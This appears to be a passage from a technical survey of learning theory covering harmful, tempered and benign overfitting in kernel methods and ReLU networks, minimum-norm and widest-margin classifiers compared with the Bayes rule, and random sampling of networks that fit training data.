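| Eigenvalues λᵢ | Limiting excess risk | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i logᵅ i), with α > 1 | 0 | benign | no well-known kernel in fixed dimension |
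| 1/iᵅ, with α > 1 | (α − 1)σ² | tempered | Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖) |
| i^(−log i), or faster decay | infinite | catastrophic | Gaussian kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖²) |

The Gaussian kernel's space contains only extremely smooth functions, so a fit has to swing far between training inputs to hit noisy labels. The Laplace kernel allows sharp corners. In d dimensions its eigenvalues fall as i^(−(d+1)/d), which gives a predicted excess risk of σ²/d. The eigenvalues of very wide ReLU networks decay at the same rate when training keeps the networks close to a kernel method.

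*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) restates the three classes using the effective rank r_k from the section on noisy labels. As k grows, the limit of k/r_k is zero in the first class, positive and finite in the second, and infinite in the third. For eigenvalues 1/iᵅ, the limit is α − 1.

The derivation of these conditions is partly heuristic because it starts from an error formula that treats the features as independent Gaussians. The formula can be checked on the kernel min(x, x′), whose eigenvalues fall as 1/i². It predicts an excess risk of σ², while the exact value is 2σ²/3, so it puts the kernel in the right class but gets the constant wrong.

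Mallinar and colleagues reproduced all three classes in experiments with pure-noise labels on a sphere. With the Gaussian kernel, the error began to grow later when the inputs had more dimensions. They also trained a small ReLU network on labels drawn from N(1, 1), so the best prediction was 1 everywhere. The network came close to the lowest possible test error early in training. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, its test error rose and settled at a level that larger training sets did not lower.

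### Why more data does not help

Proofs that the smallest fit is not benign rest on simple geometry. If n training points are spread evenly over a unit square, neighbours are about 1/√n apart. Suppose the fit passes through a noisy label and remains wrong within a distance of 0.2/√n. The affected disc has an area of about 0.126/n, so n such discs cover about 13% of the square, whether n is a hundred or a million. In d dimensions the spacing is of order n^(−1/d), and each neighbourhood again has a volume of order 1/n.

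A fit could avoid this by returning to the true function faster, but that requires narrow bumps, which have a large norm. For example, suppose the squared norm integrates the squares of a function and its first and second derivatives over three-dimensional space. A narrow bump of height one and radius δ then has a squared norm of order 1/δ, so halving the radius doubles the squared norm. The bumps in the smallest fit are therefore not much narrower than the spacing between the points.

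Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) prove in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that adjusting the width of the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖) does not make the minimum-norm interpolator consistent. They assume an odd input dimension, a smooth target function that is not zero everywhere, noise of ±1, and inputs in the unit ball whose density stays between two positive constants. With probability close to one, the excess risk then exceeds a positive constant for every c at once, so even choosing c after seeing the data does not help.

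The proof splits the possible widths into two ranges. When c is at most of order n^(1/d), the fit is smooth enough for the neighbourhood argument to apply. When c is larger, the fit drops towards zero between the training points and is too small overall to match the true function.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, extend the result well beyond kernels. The Sobolev space W^(k,p) contains the functions whose derivatives up to order k have a finite integral when raised to the power p. Only p = 2 gives a kernel method. Their assumptions are mild:

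- The inputs fill a bounded region with a smooth boundary, and their density stays between two positive constants.
- The labels have light tails, and their distribution changes continuously with the input.
- At every input, a random label is worse than the best prediction by a fixed amount with at least a fixed probability.
- The best predictor itself belongs to the space.
- The loss does not grow too fast, which allows squared error and most other regression losses.

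They also require d/p < k < 1.5d/p. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − ε, every interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the minimum then has an excess risk of at least

Cγ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C depends on the problem but not on n.

The factor γ matters because training algorithms rarely reach the exact minimum. In the three-dimensional example, k = p = 2 and the exponent is −6. Multiplying the norm by γ multiplies the squared norm by γ², so each bump's radius can shrink by a factor of γ² and its volume by a factor of γ⁶. A fit with twice the minimum norm could therefore have a lower bound 64 times smaller, but the bound still does not fall as data accumulate.

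The lower limit on k ensures that functions in the space have definite values at individual points. The upper limit is so restrictive that, with p = 2 and a whole number of derivatives, the theorem applies only to problems with at least three input variables. For functions of one variable, it covers only k = 1 with p between 1 and 1.5. The upper limit appears to come from the method of proof, which must control the norm when some training points lie unusually close together.

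*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) supports that reading. For kernels on a sphere that depend only on the angle between inputs, it proves that the expected excess risk of the exact fit stays above a constant times σ² at any Sobolev smoothness for which the kernel method is defined. The result covers kernels that describe infinitely wide ReLU networks. Another theorem in the paper, for p = 2 and a range of smoothness similar to that in Karhadkar and colleagues' result, does not require an exact fit. It requires only that the training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and that the norm is at most a constant times that of the smallest interpolator. Gradient descent that stops too late and ridge regression with too small a penalty both meet these conditions.

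### Many dimensions and narrow spikes

These lower bounds can become weak with more input variables. Halving a ball's radius leaves a quarter of its area in two dimensions but only about a millionth of its volume in twenty, so the region near a noisy point can be a negligible share of the space. The predicted excess risk of the Laplace kernel, σ²/d, also goes to zero as d grows. Rakhlin and Zhai cite earlier work in which minimum-norm kernel fits generalise well when d grows in proportion to n. How fast d must grow in general is still unclear, and Karhadkar and colleagues list the range between fixed and very high dimension as an open problem.

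In a fixed dimension, the remedy is to change the norm so that narrow bumps become cheap. Haas and colleagues add a narrow spike to a smooth kernel k̃:

k(x, x′) = k̃(x, x′) + ρ·spike((x − x′)/width),

where the spike has height one. If it is narrower than the gaps between training inputs, it adds ρ to the diagonal of K̃, the smooth kernel's matrix, and almost nothing elsewhere. At a new input the spikes have died away, so the prediction is close to

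k̃(x, X)(K̃ + ρI)⁻¹y,

which is kernel ridge regression with penalty ρ.

With a single training example with label 1, k̃ = 1 at zero distance and ρ = 0.25, the fit's coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8. At the training input, the smooth part contributes 0.8 and the spike 0.2, which reproduces the label exactly. Just outside the spike, the prediction is 0.8, the same as ridge regression's. The weak features in the earlier linear example absorbed noise in this way because there were so many of them, whereas here the kernel's designer adds the spike to absorb it.

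Haas and colleagues prove that overfitting with such kernels is benign in any fixed dimension if ρ goes to zero more slowly than n^(−¼) and the spikes are somewhat narrower than n^(−2/d), which is roughly the distance between the closest pair among n random points. With a suitable ρ, the excess risk falls at the best possible rate for smooth target functions, up to a factor of log² n. This is consistent with the lower bounds because a spiky fit has an ordinary Sobolev norm far above any fixed multiple of the minimum.

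Seen as a Gaussian process prior, the new kernel describes a smooth function plus a second function that varies almost independently from point to point, like label noise with variance ρ. The minimum-norm rule succeeds here because its norm already models the noise.

Haas and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by adding a small, rapid sine wave (height about 0.014, frequency 100) to the ReLU activation. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one fitted every label and had nearly the lowest possible test error. Removing the sine terms after training left a smooth function close to the true one. Other heights and frequencies worked less well, and it is not known how to design such activations for larger networks or harder data.

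### One-dimensional ReLU networks

A network's own weights can also define the norm. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study functions of one variable computed by a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, plus a straight line that costs nothing. The learner chooses the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. This is equivalent to minimising

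∫√(1 + x²)·|f″(x)|dx,

the total change in slope, with changes further from zero counting slightly more. No kernel has this norm.

The fit consists of straight pieces, which can meet between data points and far above the labels. Suppose the labels at x = 0.29, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.41 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Joining the points gives a function that rises steeply, stays at 1 and then falls steeply. The smallest network instead continues the steep rise past 0.30 until it meets the backward extension of the steep fall, at x = 0.35 and a height of 6. Both functions change slope by 200 in total, but one bend in the middle adds 211.9 to the quantity being minimised, while two bends at the ends add 212.1. If the outer points were moved to within 0.001 of the inner ones, the spike would reach a height of 51.

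Because of these spikes, whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic depends on how error is measured. For inputs drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered for the average of |error|ᵖ when p is below 2, with a constant that grows as 1/(2 − p). For squared error it is catastrophic. By a rough count, the chance of a spike higher than H falls roughly as 1/H², because a tall spike requires two unusually close pairs of inputs, one on each side of an ordinary gap. The average pth power of the height is therefore finite only for p below 2.

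Joining the points with straight lines is tempered for squared error too, so the catastrophic overfitting comes from minimizing the network's norm as well as from the noise. It also depends on the random spacing of the inputs. On an even grid, no two inputs are unusually close, and the minimum-norm network is tempered for every fixed p.

Even for absolute error, the guarantee holds with high probability but not on average over training sets. In rare training sets, the first two inputs nearly coincide, and the network continues the steep line through them to the edge of the interval. The resulting errors are large enough to make the average infinite. Mallinar and colleagues define their classes by this average, so they would call the same learner catastrophic for absolute error too.

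In classification, only the sign of the output matters, so a tall spike causes no more error than a low one of the same width. Joshi and colleagues note that a concurrent analysis of one-dimensional ReLU classifiers found tempered overfitting.

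## Linear classifiers compared with random separators and the Bayes rule

In classification the labels are +1 and −1, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx. It fits an example when ywᵀx is positive, so each example imposes an inequality on the weights instead of an equation. A separator is a weight vector that classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its predictions, so only its direction matters. The separators form a cone, and a learner has to choose one direction from it.

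### The smallest weights and the widest margin

A classifier's boundary is the set of inputs for which wᵀx = 0. The margin of a separator is the distance from this boundary to the nearest training input, which is the smallest value of yᵢwᵀxᵢ/‖w‖. Minimising ‖w‖ over all separators has no solution, because shrinking a separator gives another separator, so we usually require yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. If we rescale a separator until its smallest yᵢwᵀxᵢ is 1, its margin is 1/‖w‖. The smallest weight vector that meets the requirement is therefore the separator with the widest margin.

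Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 3), both with label +1. The separators are the weight vectors (w₁, w₂) with both weights positive. Requiring an output of at least 1 on each input gives w₁ ≥ 1 and 3w₂ ≥ 1, so the minimum-norm solution is (1, 1/3), and its margin is about 0.95.

Gradient descent can reach this direction without any constraint. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ywᵀx)), keeps falling as the weights of a separator grow, so the weights do not converge to a finite solution. Their direction does converge to that of the widest-margin separator, as *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) notes.

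Another minimum-norm classifier treats the labels as numbers and uses the smallest w with wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, bound its error by a quantity that grows with the norm of w and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the example, w is again (1, 1/3), because both inputs lie exactly at the margin. In general the two solutions differ, because some inputs may lie farther than the margin from the widest-margin separator.

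### Why the smallest separator is no longer Bayes-optimal

Suppose a true direction w⋆ produces the labels without noise, and every direction is equally likely in advance. The data rule out all directions outside the cone and leave those inside it equally likely. In regression, the minimum-norm interpolator was Bayes-optimal because reflecting any exact fit through it gave another exact fit. In classification, such a reflection can leave the cone. For example, (1, 4) is a separator, but its reflection through the line along (1, 1/3) is (3.2, −2.6), which misclassifies the input (0, 3).

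The margin also depends on the lengths of the inputs, which are irrelevant to the problem. Replacing the input (0, 3) with (0, 1) leaves the cone unchanged, since both inputs rule out the same directions, but it moves the widest-margin direction from (1, 1/3) to (1, 1).

For a new input, the Bayes rule minimizes the probability of error by taking the majority vote of the directions in the cone. In the example, this vote always agrees with (1, 1), the direction through the middle of the cone. If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that two classifiers disagree is the angle between them divided by 180°. The expected error is then 12.5% for the Bayes rule, 16.7% for a separator drawn at random from the cone, and 16.9% for the smallest solution, which has the widest margin.

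If the prior is correct, a random separator has at most twice the expected error of the vote. When a share m of the cone disagrees with the majority on an input, the vote is wrong with probability m, and a random separator is wrong with probability 2m(1 − m). In regression the corresponding ratio was exactly two.

### Error rates for a noise-free teacher

Statistical physicists studied this problem in high dimensions in the late 1980s and 1990s. A "teacher" with random weights w⋆ labels n Gaussian inputs by the sign of xᵀw⋆, and a "student" learns from the labelled examples. A student at angle θ to the teacher has error θ/π. The results depend on α = n/d, the inverse of the overparameterisation ratio γ. Since the labels have no noise, separators exist at every α, even far above 1.

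| Rule | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | Large α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random separator | 48.0% | 33.8% | 0.625/α |
| Widest margin | 42.0% | 26.6% | 0.5005/α |
| Bayes rule | 42.0% | 25.4% | 0.442/α |

*Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) gives all three large-α constants and credits them to earlier papers. The review chapter *Neural Networks* has the same values for the random separator and the Bayes rule, rounded to 0.62 and 0.44. A problem set from Leipzig University derives the widest-margin constant from two equations for the student's angle and margin. With little data, the widest-margin separator is almost optimal. With a great deal of data, its error is 13% above the Bayes error, and a random separator's error is 41% above the Bayes error.

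That 41% corresponds to a factor of √2. Opper and Haussler (1991) also obtained this factor for noisy labels, under certain assumptions, in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*. For noise-free labels, it follows from a short geometric argument. Let R be the typical cosine of the angle between a random separator and the truth. The truth is also a random member of the cone, so two random separators have a typical cosine of R too. The average of many random unit-length separators then has squared length R and inner product R with the truth, so its cosine with the truth is R/√R = √R. For small angles, taking the square root of the cosine divides the angle by √2.

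The argument also works when the teacher isn't a typical member of the sampled set. If the typical cosine is r between a sampled student and the teacher and q between two sampled students, the cosine between the average student and the teacher is r/√q. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives the corresponding error, arccos(r/√q)/π, which is always lower than a single student's.

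*Neural Networks* describes the Bayes rule as impossible for a single linear classifier. That is generally true in a few dimensions, because a majority vote can have a bent boundary, but in the high-dimensional limit the vote agrees with the average vector on almost every input. Watkin (1993), in *Optimal Learning with a Neural Network*, found that one optimally trained linear classifier can learn such a rule as well as any network. Buhot and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that trained a single classifier by gradient descent on a specially designed loss.

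Their results also show that the best direction, the Bayes direction, lies close to the cone's boundary, even though it is the cone's centre of mass. Some training inputs are therefore arbitrarily close to the Bayes direction's decision boundary, although most are further from it than the widest margin. When all inputs have the same length, the widest-margin direction is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the cone. The physicists' formulas imply that the cone is far from round, with much of its volume away from this ball. Some learners that misclassify a few training examples have a lower error on new inputs than the widest-margin separator.

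The early derivations used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proved the error formulas for linear classifiers trained on a convex loss with a squared-norm penalty. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues had already proved the formula for the Bayes rule in 2019. With the best penalty, logistic regression comes extremely close to the Bayes error, and the widest-margin classifier comes slightly less close. The error of all these methods falls as 1/α, but standard margin-based bounds guarantee only a rate of 1/√α.

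Squared loss does much worse, and Aubin and colleagues find that ridge regression never comes close to the Bayes error. The smallest w with wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ, which is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero, does particularly badly near α = 1. The sign of xᵀw⋆ is not a linear function of x, and the best linear approximation leaves a residual with variance 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. This residual acts like label noise, so the peak at γ = 1 returns. The classifier's error is 42% at α = 0.1 and 34% at α = 0.5. It then rises to 38% at α = 0.9, where the Bayes error is 27%, and to 50% at α = 1.

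### Bayes point machines

A Bayes point machine is a single classifier that approximates the vote of many classifiers. For linear classifiers, the usual choice is the average weight vector of the posterior. One way to estimate this average is to simulate a billiard ball bouncing inside the cone of weight vectors that separate the training data, and average its path.

The average classifier and the majority vote agree if the posterior is symmetric about its mean, but a cone is not, so they can disagree. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021) bounds the average classifier's error with a result from convex geometry. If a plane cuts a convex body in two, the part that contains the centre of mass has at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%. So whenever the average classifier gets an input wrong, at least 37% of the classifiers in the posterior do too,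 and its error is at most e times that of a random draw. The vote's error is at most twice that of a random draw, because the vote is wrong only when at least half the posterior is. Both bounds hold even if the prior is wrong.

These are worst cases, and voting usually helps. Bernstein and colleagues restate a bound on the vote's error that uses the average squared vote balance, where the balance is the share voting +1 minus the share voting −1. If random draws have an error of 40% and this average is 0.05, the vote's error is at most 1 − (1 − 0.8)²/0.05 = 20%.

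Their main observation concerns a Gaussian process prior and a posterior that keeps only the functions with the correct signs at the training inputs. The average of these functions is the minimum-norm interpolator of their average training outputs. In the two-input example with a standard Gaussian prior, these average outputs are 0.80 and 2.39. Interpolating them gives the Bayes direction, (1, 1), whereas interpolating the labels, which are both 1, gives (1, 1/3).

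The average outputs are hard to compute for more than a few examples. Bernstein and colleagues therefore replace the posterior with one in which the training outputs have the required signs but are otherwise independent with equal variances. The average outputs then have equal magnitudes, so the average of the modified posterior, its Bayes point, is the minimum-norm interpolator of the original ±1 labels. Bernstein adopts this posterior in the later thesis partly because it is much easier to sample from.

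Bernstein and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with even and odd digits as the two classes. The interpolator had almost exactly the same error as the vote of 100,000 sampled functions, and both did much better than the average sampled function. However, the samples came from the modified posterior, so the test does not measure the distance from the true Bayes rule. In the teacher problem, that distance is negligible at α = 0.1 but large at α = 0.9, where there are almost as many examples as weights. The true training outputs are then strongly correlated, but the modified posterior treats them as independent.

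### How rare good separators are

The teacher problem has noise-free labels. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study random separators when even the true direction u makes mistakes. Their two data models share a signal-to-noise ratio λ, which stays fixed as the dimension grows:

- In the Gaussian mixture model, the two labels are equally likely and the input is x = y√λu plus standard Gaussian noise. The inputs form two overlapping clouds.
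- In the logistic model, x is standard Gaussian and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−√λuᵀx)).

At λ = 1 the true direction misclassifies about 16% of new inputs in the mixture model and 32% in the logistic model. Separators still exist when α is small, for the same reason that a linear model with many weights can fit noisy labels.

Chen and El Alaoui measure a separator by its overlap with u, the cosine of the angle between them. They prove that for small enough α, the share of separators with overlap near x is roughly exp(−d·I(x)). The function I does not depend on the particular training set, and it is zero at a single value x⋆ and positive elsewhere. All but an exponentially small share of the separators therefore have an overlap close to x⋆, and so almost the same error. The result holds with high probability over the training data in both models, and also for separators with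 a prescribed margin, which may be negative.

The value x⋆ reflects a balance between two effects. Directions close to u are more likely to classify the training examples correctly, but they are far rarer. In 3,000 dimensions, before accounting for the data, directions with overlap 0.3 are about 10⁶¹ times rarer than directions with overlap near zero. With few examples, the advantage of a better direction offsets only a small part of this difference.

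Chen and El Alaoui then compared x⋆ with the output of two algorithms at d = 3,000 and λ = 1, for values of α up to 1. They averaged 20 trials with fresh data at each setting. One algorithm was gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a step size of 1.5 and at most 500 steps. The other was a convex program that finds the separator most closely aligned with the label-weighted average of the inputs, v = (1/n)Σyᵢxᵢ. Both did much better than a typical separator at every α tested and in both data models. When α is small enough for the theorem to apply, only an exponentially small share of separators do as well. The proof does not establish whether that range extends to α = 1.

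Theory supports the same conclusion for the logistic model. When the convex program is allowed a very negative margin, its solution has an overlap of order √α, while a typical separator has an overlap of order at most α. Chen and El Alaoui note that this gap disappears as α grows, because the cone of separators shrinks around the true direction.

### Comparing directions instead of vectors

Neither algorithm is exactly the minimum-norm oracle, which here returns the widest-margin separator. Gradient descent approaches that separator only in the limit of many steps. If it starts at zero, its first step is in the direction of v. With 3,000-dimensional inputs and a step size of 1.5, this step is so long that a typical training example has a score ywᵀx of more than 2,000, where the logistic loss is practically flat. Later steps depend almost entirely on misclassified examples, so the run can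 end far from the widest margin.

The convex program is defined in terms of v, which is the Bayes direction in the mixture model. In this model, the posterior over directions θ is proportional to exp(√λ·n·vᵀθ), so it is symmetric about v, and the majority vote is the sign of vᵀx. The program returns v whenever v separates the data.

The vector v need not separate the training examples. In high dimensions, it misclassifies each one with probability Φ(−√(1/α + λ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With λ = 1 and d = 3,000, v makes an average of 0.14 mistakes on 300 examples at α = 0.1, but 62 on 1,500 examples at α = 0.5. At small α, the solution of the convex program therefore usually coincides with the Bayes rule.

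The published plot does not show this, because it measures squared distance from u, which gives the Bayes estimate an advantage. The algorithms' estimates and the random separators have length one, while the Bayes estimate is the posterior mean, whose squared length is only αλ/(1 + αλ). For λ = 1 and α = 0.1, its squared distance from u is 0.91. Rescaling it to length one raises the squared distance to 1.40 without changing its predictions. Even the zero vector, at squared distance 1, is closer to u than any unit vector whose overlap with u is below one half.

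Overlaps make a fairer comparison. In the mixture model, the Bayes direction has overlap √(αλ/(1 + αλ)), and a direction with overlap x has error Φ(−√λx). The table uses λ = 1 and the high-dimensional limit. The values for random separators come from solving Chen and El Alaoui's equations, and those for the average of all separators come from r/√q.

| Direction | Overlap, α = 0.1 | Error | Overlap, α = 0.5 | Error |
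|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random separator | 0.07 | 47% | 0.28 | 39% |
| One posterior sample | 0.09 | 46% | 0.33 | 37% |
| Smallest fit to the ±1 labels | 0.29 | 39% | 0.41 | 34% |
| Widest margin | 0.29 | 39% | 0.47 | 32% |
| Average of all separators | 0.30 | 38% | 0.53 | 30% |
| Bayes direction | 0.30 | 38% | 0.58 | 28% |

The widest-margin separator also does much better than a typical separator, so Chen and El Alaoui's conclusion also holds for the minimum-norm oracle. But the average of all separators is better still, and at α = 0.1 it nearly matches the Bayes direction. A random separator does badly mainly because it is a single draw. A single draw from the correct posterior is hardly better, even though it uses the true noise level and generally does not separate the training data.

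At α = 0.5, the requirement to separate noisy data starts to matter. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* proves that, in a mixture model with fixed signal strength, every separator has excess error at least of order n/d when d is much larger than n. This matches the error that fitting noise adds in regression. Gradient descent that stops early can avoid this added error.

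### The dispute over abundance

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They drew 10,000 random separators for each of several image problems and measured each separator's accuracy on 5,000 test images. With 350 training images of handwritten zeros and ones, each 784 pixels, nearly all separators were at least 95% accurate. For shirts and trousers, about 60% reached 95%, and nearly all reached 92%.

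Theisen and colleagues then looked for bad separators by adding misleading examples to the training set. Gradient descent on the enlarged set found separators of the original data with a test error of nearly 100%. Random sampling almost never finds such separators, so bounds on the worst exact fit are of little use for predicting the error of a typical one. They also conjectured that the errors of random separators concentrate around one value as the model grows. Chen and El Alaoui have since proved this for their two models at small α.

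The disagreement is about how good that typical value is. To calculate it, Theisen and colleagues scale the inputs to length one and assume that yᵢyⱼxᵢᵀxⱼ has the same positive value ρ for every pair of examples. The typical error is then (1 − ρ)/(nρ), which goes to zero as the number of examples n grows.

The assumption requires a signal that grows with the dimension. Chen and El Alaoui calculate that the separation between the two clouds would have to grow faster than √d log n. In the mixture model with λ = 1 and d = 3,000, these products average about 0.0003 but vary by about 0.018 from pair to pair. Taking the average as ρ would give an impossible error of 1/(αλ), which is 10 at α = 0.1. At a fixed λ, the error of typical separators stays well above the best achievable when data are few.

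The two papers also use "good" in different senses. Chen and El Alaoui describe the earlier claim as saying that most separators are close to Bayes-optimal, but Theisen and colleagues define good relative to the worst separator. Their mixture simulations used fixed signal strengths, the stronger of which corresponds to λ = 25. At that strength, with half as many examples as weights, Chen and El Alaoui's equations give a typical separator an error of about 6%, assuming they still apply at this α. That is very good compared with the worst separator, whose error is near 100%, but the widest-margin separator misclassifies only about five inputs in a million, and the Bayes direction about one in a million.

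## Neural networks drawn at random until they fit

The random separators of the previous section are networks with a single layer. For deeper networks, the simplest way to sample an exact fit is guess and check, which means drawing all the weights from a prior, testing the network on the training set, and starting again if it makes a mistake. The method uses no gradients, so it shows how well a network can generalise without any bias from training.

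Guess and check is extremely slow. If each randomly drawn network has a 50% chance of labeling each example correctly, independently of the others, it fits 16 examples about once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. Most experiments therefore use tiny training sets.

### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data exactly, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not. If so, almost any method that finds an exact fit should find one that generalises well, and the implicit bias of gradient descent would matter little.

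The best argument for the hypothesis is that many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions have the most settings. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with computer programs stored as strings of C bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first "END" marker. A program that takes 20 bits, including its marker, leaves the other C − 20 bits free. A uniformly random string therefore computes the same function with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, however large C is, while the probability for a function that needs all C bits may be as low as 2^−C. Large networks have similar redundancy. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

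Measurements of trained networks also support this. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volume around a trained network by moving away from it in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold. They also trained networks on data with extra wrongly labelled images. These networks still fit the original images but predicted badly, and they usually occupied much less volume. Wrong labels amounting to about 3% of the training set were enough to make a noticeable difference.

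The same measurements are evidence against a stronger version of the hypothesis. A network trained on all 60,000 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, also fits any 600 of them, and it generalises far better than a network trained on those 600 alone. But when only the 600 images define the loss, the region around the better network has much less volume than the region around the worse one. This suggests that the best fits are rare when data are scarce, though each measurement covers only one region, and many small regions could together have more volume than a large one.

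### Tests with a few training images

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by training networks with several methods that use no gradients, including guess and check. With few training examples, these networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

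*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* traces much of this agreement to the starting weights. In its main experiment, each method fit 2,000 networks to 16 training images of zeros and sevens, using LeNet, a small convolutional image classifier. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, scaled to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check stayed about the same.

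The scale of the randomly drawn weights matters only for SGD. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number rescales the outputs but leaves every predicted class unchanged. Narrowing the prior therefore does not help a sampled classifier, although it helped sampled fits in linear regression. With SGD, large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients almost vanish once every training example is classified correctly. Training then nearly stops, even if some examples are still very close to the boundary.

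Comparing networks of different widths raises a second problem. Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by their loss after dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' norms. This product overstates how steeply the output can change, by an amount that tends to differ between narrow and wide networks. Within a group, sampled networks appeared to improve with width, but using a closer estimate of the steepness reversed the trend.

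Plain test accuracy, which needs no such normalisation, rose with width for SGD but stayed nearly flat for guess and check, so the benefit of width came from training. Adding layers made sampled networks worse, and it either hurt SGD-trained networks or made no difference to them. The paper attributes the effect of depth to the architecture, but only for training sets this small.

The most direct test ran SGD on sampled networks that already fitted the data. Almost all of them improved, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. So in this problem, the most accurate networks take up only a small part of the weight space that fits the data, and SGD moves towards them.

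Some of the gap may come from using single sampled networks. If the truth were a typical draw from the prior, no learner could have an average error below half that of a sampled network, and half is 8.6% here. SGD's error was 3.7%, so telling zeros from sevens is probably easier than a typical problem under this prior. A vote among many sampled networks could then be much more accurate than one of them, as it was for the Gaussian process classifiers in the previous section.

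### Counting networks by their accuracy

Pakman and colleagues extended the comparison to ten classes and up to 600 training images, where guess and check would never finish. The weights in their networks are all +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

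The algorithm takes a random walk through weight space, proposing to flip a few weights at a time (between three and nine in most runs). If the proposal changes the accuracies from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′), the walk accepts it with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)),

where g is the current estimate. After each step, the algorithm multiplies g at the current accuracies by a factor f above 1, which makes another visit there less likely. The walk therefore spreads out from common accuracies to very rare ones. Once it has visited all of them about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with √f and continues. As f approaches 1, g settles near the true counts, up to a common factor. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

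The base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many hidden units in its first fully connected layer. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set showing clothes. For each case, Pakman and colleagues compared the most common test accuracy among exact fits with the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. On MNIST, the most common accuracy for the base network was 28.5% with 30 training images and 75.0% with 600, while gradient descent averaged 58.7% and 88.5%.

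The table shows full-batch gradient descent's lead in percentage points. The last two columns show the typical fit's error divided by that of gradient descent.

| Images and network | Lead, 30 images | Lead, 300 images | Lead, 600 images | Error ratio, 30 images | Error ratio, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
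| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. This could explain why guess-and-check experiments on a few images contradict a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that typical networks that fit the training data were about as good as highly optimised networks trained with SGD, or better, in many problems, although in one example the effect disappeared for wide enough networks.

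The trend is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The deeper network's lead on MNIST grew between 300 and 600 images, and with mini-batch SGD the lead grew in three of the six cases. A lead measured in percentage points also shrinks as both methods approach perfect accuracy. Measured by the ratio of errors, the lead of full-batch gradient descent grew on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST.

In every case, the accuracies of exact fits clustered more tightly around the typical value as the training set grew. Wider sampled networks were usually a little more accurate, unlike in the guess-and-check experiments. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets, and note that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks.

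### Matrix factorisation, where width hurts and depth helps

Matrix factorisation is simple enough that one can work out mathematically how width and depth affect sampling. The learner must find an unknown matrix from a few linear measurements, such as some of its entries. It models the matrix as a product W = W_L⋯W₁, which is a network with L layers and no activation function. The width is the inner dimension of the product.

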